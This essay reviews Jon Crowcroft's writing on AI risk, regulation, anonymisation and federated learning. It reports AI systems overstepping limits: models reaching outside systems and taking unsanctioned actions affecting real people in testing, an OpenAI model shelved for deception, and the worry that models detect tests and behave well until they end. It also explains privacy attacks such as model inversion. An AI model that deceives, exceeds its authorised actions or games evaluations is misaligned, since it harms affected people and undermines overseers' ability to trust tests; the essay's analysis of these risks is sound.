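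This is a sensible view of responsibility, but responsibility is different from control. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they didn't command. Developers train an LLM and then test it to find out how it behaves, rather than writing out its behaviour as a list of instructions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, a risk that toolmakers do not usually have to estimate for their tools. The report also lists limits to its argument, including that the models may have more hidden abilities than the company believes.

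Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again judged catastrophic risk to be low. However, it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early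 warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Incidents during testing give Crowcroft some support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models gained access to outside systems after a human error had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a separate British government test, a model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. People set up all of these tests and are responsible for them, as Crowcroft would say, but they did not intend what the models did.

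OpenAI found a related problem before release. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests, reportedly showing more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Holding back a product that fails its tests is normal engineering, though it is unusual to test whether a product will deceive people. The delay costs money, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity.

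Researchers who take extinction seriously can agree that the ordinary failures Crowcroft lists are real and still doubt that ordinary engineering is enough. Aircraft became safe because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes. That method requires failures that people can see and survive. Tests will not reveal a failure in time if a model detects them and behaves well until they end, and no one would be left to investigate an extinction.

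The probability of such a catastrophe is still a matter of opinion rather than measurement. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction. METR's reviews support Crowcroft on the models of mid-2026, but the limited capability of those models is not a reason for confidence in more capable ones.

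### An Asilomar conference for AI

In 2026 Crowcroft appeared to change his view. On an undated slide headed *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, he compares AI to "recombinent DNA+Bugs" and writes that "this stuff is too dangerous to let loose". One of the two papers he links to appeared in March 2026, so the slide is no older than that. Under "How to combat?" he links to a page about the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels that led humanity to ban thinking machines. He then adds that "perhaps we need some HCAI research", referring to human-centred AI, which is designed around the people who use it.

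The 1975 Asilomar conference in California dealt with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Crowcroft's "piffle" post wrongly says that the conference produced a consensus not to work on the technique, and that the Pugwash conferences did the same for atom bombs. Stilgoe explains in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that scientists had already declared a moratorium in 1974, and that the Asilomar meeting agreed guidelines under which work could continue. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists put off a few experiments. Pugwash brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control, but both sides went on building bombs.

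Stilgoe criticizes Asilomar because the researchers who would have to follow the rules also set the agenda. The Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at the same place in 2017, and Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, discussed the resulting Asilomar Principles with one of the participants. The principles were voluntary, and six years later the institute was calling for a pause.

Crowcroft labels his first link "Dumbing Down Doctors", but it leads to a study of software developers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for complete solutions. They did not finish the tasks significantly faster than the others. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, with the biggest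 gap on questions about finding errors.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four who handed over all the coding finished fastest but averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so better learners may have asked better questions. "Dumbing down" is a rude but fair summary of the main result. Shen and Tamkin mention doctors only in passing, noting a concern that medical staff trained with AI might not learn to recognise some conditions by eye.

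The second label, "Bad Vibes in the Dark Web", is a pun on vibe coding, which means getting an AI to write software from plain-language requests. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for its effects on cybercrime forums, some of them on the dark web. Hughes works in Crowcroft's department at Cambridge. The team collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from the three years after ChatGPT's release and closely analysed 3,203. Beginners got little useful help from AI, while experienced programmers mostly saved time on routine code. The clearest uses were in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

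Hughes and colleagues also found that the safeguards on mainstream models helped somewhat, since ways around them often stopped working within days. Their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic", although they consider AI-assisted harassment, especially of women, an urgent problem. In a later sample, AI coding tools had become routine on the forums by July 2026 but had not transformed cybercrime. The team studied forums that anyone can join, so the findings may not hold for closed criminal groups or states, or for attacks since then. But it is odd to cite the paper for the claim that AI is too dangerous to let loose, particularly as its introduction says that scenarios of AI seizing control of infrastructure "seem to be science fiction".

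The slide probably expresses a serious worry about present harms, with a joke attached. Both papers are about things people already do with AI, and Crowcroft does not mention superintelligence or extinction. He had made the *Dune* joke before, in *Weaponising jon’s research* (Crowcroft, 2024), a talk about the harm that his own research might do, when he asked students what had happened to AI before the story begins. One of his examples in that talk was equipment for inspecting internet traffic, which he linked to surveillance by America's National Security Agency. The joke therefore does not suggest that he took the danger lightly.

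Crowcroft seems to have changed his mind about dangerous AI. In 2023 he called it a red herring and doubted that a convention on AI would achieve much, but by 2026 he was asking for a conference because AI was dangerous. The papers he cites support something milder than the Butlerian Jihad. Shen and Tamkin want people to adopt AI carefully so that they keep learning, and Hughes and colleagues want companies to keep improving their safeguards. Both are close to what the biologists actually agreed in 1975, which was to continue their work, with precautions.

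## Personal data, concentrated power and the small data alternative

Crowcroft has worried most consistently about where AI companies get their data and how much power that data gives them. In his notes of 18 May 2023, the earliest of his AI posts, he tried to explain why American "tech bros" were asking for regulation. Two days earlier, Sam Altman had told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Crowcroft's first explanation was that the European Union was about to regulate AI anyway. He also thought the companies were in trouble over training data, since they may have used copyrighted work without payment and personal data without consent.

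His list of data problems includes model inversion, which means recovering private training data, or facts about the people in it, from a trained model. For example, a web page in the training data may give someone's ten-digit phone number. A model not trained on that page would give the right digits a probability of about one in ten billion. A model that has memorised the page may give them a probability close to one after the words that come just before the number, so an attacker only has to type those words. In a related attack, membership inference, an unusually high probability shows that a particular record was in the training data, which is damaging in itself if the data came from an HIV clinic.

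### Why companies ask for rules

Crowcroft's other explanation was commercial. Developers could already get free models that did most of what OpenAI's did, and a leaked Google memo contained the admission "we have no moat". He thought this undermined the business of OpenAI and Microsoft, and in August he wondered whether the hype about LLMs was a "regulatory capture plan". Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the companies it is meant to restrain.

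He was wrong to credit the free models, including Meta's LLaMA, with data that raised no copyright or privacy problems. Four months later, Crowcroft and Grossman's slides cited a lawsuit in which Sarah Silverman and two other writers accused Meta of training LLaMA on their books.

The suspicion about motives is plausible in general. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is most likely where technology changes fast, regulators know less than the companies and a few firms hold most of the resources. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep competitors out, and have more often exploited existing rules.

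The companies' 2023 proposals are mixed evidence for Crowcroft's suspicion. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published days after his notes, would have let companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. That would probably have exempted the free models of the time. Microsoft's blueprint from the same year fits his suspicion better. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), it proposed that a regulator license both the deployment of models and the data centres that train them. Those requirements are easier to meet for a company that owns data centres.

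By 2026 the companies disagreed about review before release. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Anthropic asked for an agency that could block a dangerous release, while Google preferred that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejected any such review.

An open letter in July 2026 came close to testing Crowcroft's theory directly. It urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. On the first day, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed and would gain most from a crackdown. But Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) soon listed OpenAI among the 32 signatories, and Google joined too. Signing a letter is easy, but a company that wanted regulation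 mainly to get rid of free models probably wouldn't have signed this one.

The industry has put more visible effort into preventing rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes attempts to block state AI laws by super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums, with backing from OpenAI and the investment firm a16z. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and investors to political groups before the midterm elections. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), one network funded by a16z's founders and OpenAI's president argues that regulation entrenches incumbents. Crowcroft suspects the same, and people who want fewer rules now use the argument in their campaigns.

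Companies can also ask for rules that are too weak to restrain them. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) examined a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let outside evaluators certify themselves and require the government to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. It would also override state laws on frontier AI, though Anthropic said after criticism that it would revise that wording. The draft would have served the company's interests, though it did not concern free competitors.

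In January, Crowcroft (2026) went further in *Re-decentralization*, writing that the largest cloud companies are bigger than countries or regulators and that "capture is almost total". That is an exaggeration. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives who had backed Donald Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed, a complaint they would not have if their companies fully controlled their regulators.

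### Finding a person in anonymous data

Removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous. On 25 July 2023 Crowcroft imagined data on 100 million people, with about 1,000 facts about each. If the facts were independent yes/no answers that split the population evenly, each would halve the number of people a record could describe. Twenty-seven facts would allow 2^27, or about 134 million, different patterns. That is enough in principle to give everyone a different one, but some people would share a pattern by chance, and slightly under half would be unique. With 40 facts, only about one person in 11,000 would share a pattern with anyone else, so a record of 1,000 facts can single out a person without a name.

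Rare facts make a person even easier to identify. Crowcroft supposed that ten fields vary along a bell curve and that the other 990 are zero for nearly everybody. If one person in 10,000 has a certain condition, knowing that someone has it cuts 100 million candidates to 10,000. A second, unrelated condition that is equally rare cuts them to about one.

Crowcroft suggested shuffling the values in each rare field among all 100 million people and leaving the ten common fields alone. The totals stay correct, and the rare conditions a snoop sees in someone's record mostly belong to other people. However, shuffling destroys correlations. Suppose 10,000 people take a drug, 10,000 have a liver disease and 2,000 are in both groups. After shuffling, the expected overlap is 10,000 × 10,000 / 100,000,000 = 1 person, so the evidence that the drug may harm the liver is lost. He expected to lose little,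 because rare fields correlate poorly with everything else, but medical researchers often need huge datasets to find rare side effects.

The ten untouched fields also identify people more easily than Crowcroft assumed. Sorting each into just eight equally common bands gives 8^10 combinations (about a billion), ten times the population. If the fields are independent, about nine people in ten would still be unique. Anyone publishing the data would have to blur those fields too. Crowcroft offered the scheme tentatively and ended by asking whether it made sense to try.

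On 7 August he proposed making ChatGPT a standard part of any test of whether data is really anonymous, because it gives an attacker so many angles to triangulate from. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran essentially that test in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, and their results strongly support his proposal. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed direct identifiers and had an LLM summarise what was left. An LLM agent with web search then tried to name each person. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

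These users had not been hiding, so they were easier to find than most people who write under a pseudonym. But Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on real interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine, though the team had to judge the matches by hand. In a separate experiment, they linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles while keeping 99% of the guesses correct. The LLM method found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method adapted from work on film ratings. A skilled investigator could use the same clues, but seldom had a reason to spend hours on an ordinary person.

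### Identity schemes and fenced-in users

Crowcroft also distrusts governments that collect identities. On 23 May 2023, writing from a conference on digital identity in Africa, he argued that people have trouble getting an official identity because they belong to a group that is already excluded, and accused the organisers of identity schemes of mistaking the lack of an identity for the cause of the exclusion. Even if a bank can verify a poor farmer's identity, he argued, it still won't lend to someone who earns too little. He added that in Britain unclaimed benefits far exceed benefit fraud, so a scheme designed to catch fraudsters has the wrong target. However, a government that wants to reach people who are missing out needs some way of knowing who they are.

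Two days later he described an alternative for Britain, in which existing services keep their own records and an app combines them with the citizen's permission. His example was Thirdfort, an app lawyers use to check clients. It can read a passport's chip and fetch financial information from a bank, without a national identity card. But it still needs the passport, which the state issues from a central register, so the example shows only that Britain can manage without a new central identity.

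People who control their own data can lose the key to it. Crowcroft suggested dividing the key among, for instance, ten friends, companies and public bodies, so that any three could restore it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir's method sets the key as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and therefore the key, but two give no information about it, because a parabola can be drawn through them and the point for any possible key.

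In the passport post of 30 May, about rethinking a stupid process, Crowcroft first recommends reusing the photograph and fingerprints that the passport may already contain. He ends with a darker idea, imagining officials looking up who sat near the traveller on the plane and measuring the sweat on the passport to "be completely creepy". The same linked records that can shorten a queue can also be used to put travellers under surveillance.

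In October he praised *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott's book about governments that forced villages, farms and cities into regular patterns, often with terrible results. Crowcroft applied the idea to the internet, whose users he called hunters and gatherers who "just got fenced in and collectively farmed". Crowcroft (2024), in *Campaign for Re-Decentralization*, argued that a company that keeps everyone's data in one place has an "infinite temptation" to use it. He also warned that with so few suppliers, one bad flaw could take down the whole digital world. Five weeks later, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most of the digital world kept running, but this was the kind of failure he had warned about.

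### Small data

Crowcroft and Wendy Grossman proposed in a September 2023 talk at Gikii to reduce that temptation with small data, meaning small, curated datasets used to train models for specific purposes. According to net.wars, they argued that an LLM needs so much text that only a few companies can collect enough, which leads to big central services that gather data by watching their users. Models trained on small data need less computing power, raise fewer copyright problems and weaken the case for collecting everything. Crowcroft and Grossman considered predicting the end of surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from records of people's behaviour, but decided this was "probably an overstatement".

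They took the idea from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. According to Grossman, the paper argued that small models trained on carefully chosen data would make fewer errors, exploit people less and do less damage to the planet. She adds that Google fired Gebru over the paper and that Geoffrey Hinton later left the company to voice "similar concerns". The comparison is loose, since Hinton later signed the statement about extinction, a fear that Crowcroft considers a distraction from harms like these.

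The speakers described four possible futures. In a federation, separately run servers would each meet a specific need, much as customer service chatbots already do. The second was an individual model that would fit in a pocket and learn from material its owner chose. Grossman compared it to the Memex, a machine for storing and linking a personal library that Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945. The third would combine the two, with pocket models working together to answer a query without sharing their owners' data. The fourth, which the speakers discussed least, was a new kind of platform with a new business model. Grossman hoped that language models might move away from central control, like local renewable energy and independently run social media.

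Miranda Mowbray's objection about data formats and scale applied to the individual models, which companies were already trying to build. A person's messages, appointments and bank records sit in different services that each store data in their own way. In his identity post, Crowcroft suggested a partial answer, that the government publish its formats and the interfaces through which programs request data, as it had for transport timetables. Ministers can require this of public bodies more easily than of foreign technology companies.

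LLMs have since weakened the part of the objection about formats. Lermen and colleagues' method worked on ordinary posts from different sites, while the older techniques needed structured data. A model that can profile a stranger from unstructured text can presumably organise its owner's bank statements. It still needs permission to fetch them, and somebody has to keep millions of personal models secure and up to date.

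### How federated learning works and how it leaks

Federated learning is the best-developed technique for sharing computation without sharing data. Crowcroft (2023), in *Scaling the Federated Edge*, describes its original form as local learning with central aggregation. Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patient records want to train one model. A server sends each hospital the current model, and each trains its copy on its own records and returns only the changes. For one of the model's numbers, the changes might be +0.5, +0.1 and −0.1. The server averages them, weighting each hospital by its number of records:

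0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.1) = +0.02

It adds 0.02 to that number, does the same for all the others and sends out the new model for the next round.

The records stay in the hospitals, but the model changes they send to the server can reveal them. In a simple linear model that takes one training step on one patient, the change to each weight equals the change to the model's constant term multiplied by the patient's value for that input. If the constant changes by 0.01 and the weights for age and daily cigarettes change by 0.7 and 0.2, the server can divide to learn that the patient is 70 and smokes 20 a day. Training on many patients at once makes individual records harder to recover but doesn't always protect every patient. Hospitals can add random noise, which makes the model less accurate, or encrypt their changes so that the server sees only the total. Encryption makes it harder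 to notice a participant who sends false changes to corrupt the model.

Crowcroft acknowledges these problems. In *The Challenges of Governance in Federated Learning* (2025), he lists model inversion, membership inference and poisoning among the threats, and says federated learning may be much harder to govern than email or the internet's address system. In *Governance of (and by) FL* (2025), he argues that federated systems might be less vulnerable to ransomware, which had just halted several large British organisations, but notes that decentralised systems tend to recentralise. By January 2026 he was saying outright that "FL is not decentralised". Whoever runs the server still chooses the model and decides who may take part, so keeping data local does more to protect privacy than to spread power.

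### How the forecasts have done

The Gikii talk predicted that text from LLMs would pollute the web and make it steadily less useful for training. This could lead to model collapse, in which rare things disappear first. If a word appears on average once in a million words, a random sample of a million words has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot pass the word on to later models.

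That mechanism is real, but it depends on each model learning only from the one before. Developers can keep older human text and select the machine-made text they use. Training on problems with checkable answers even uses a model's own output to improve it. Systems proved new theorems in 2026, after three years of chatbots writing on the web, so pollution had not stopped progress by then. In their slides, Crowcroft and Grossman also expected "little change" from LLMs in the long term and cited advice to go back to asking human programmers for code, which now looks badly out of date.

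The forecast about small models was more accurate. A year after the talk, net.wars reported that small, fine-tuned models could run on a phone, as the two had guessed. It was covering a demonstration by Michael Veale, another speaker at Gikii, of how users of Civitai, a site for open-source generative tools, could retrain and combine such models until it was hard to tell which ones the site should remove. A company cannot recall a harmful model from thousands of phones the way it can switch off a central service. Training on small devices is also advancing. Digital Watch's *New federated learning approach highlights shift towards decentralised and privacy-preserving AI* describes an MIT method for phones, sensors and smartwatches.

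The talk left out a future in which companies train large models on huge amounts of data and then give them away as open-weight models. Users can run these models themselves and keep their queries private, which gives them some of the independence Crowcroft wanted without relying on small data. The people whose data was used in training gain nothing. If a model has memorised someone's address, its developer can try to remove the address from later versions but not from copies already downloaded.

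Giving models away also leaves the power to make the next one with whoever can pay to train it. In June 2023 Crowcroft called $4 million for a training run unsustainable, two months after Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Nic Lane, who works in the same Cambridge department, expected federated methods to spread the burden. Lane (2024) predicted that developers would use them to train the strongest LLMs in the relatively near future, because progress depends on more and more computing power and data. Two years later, the leading models still come from a handful of companies.
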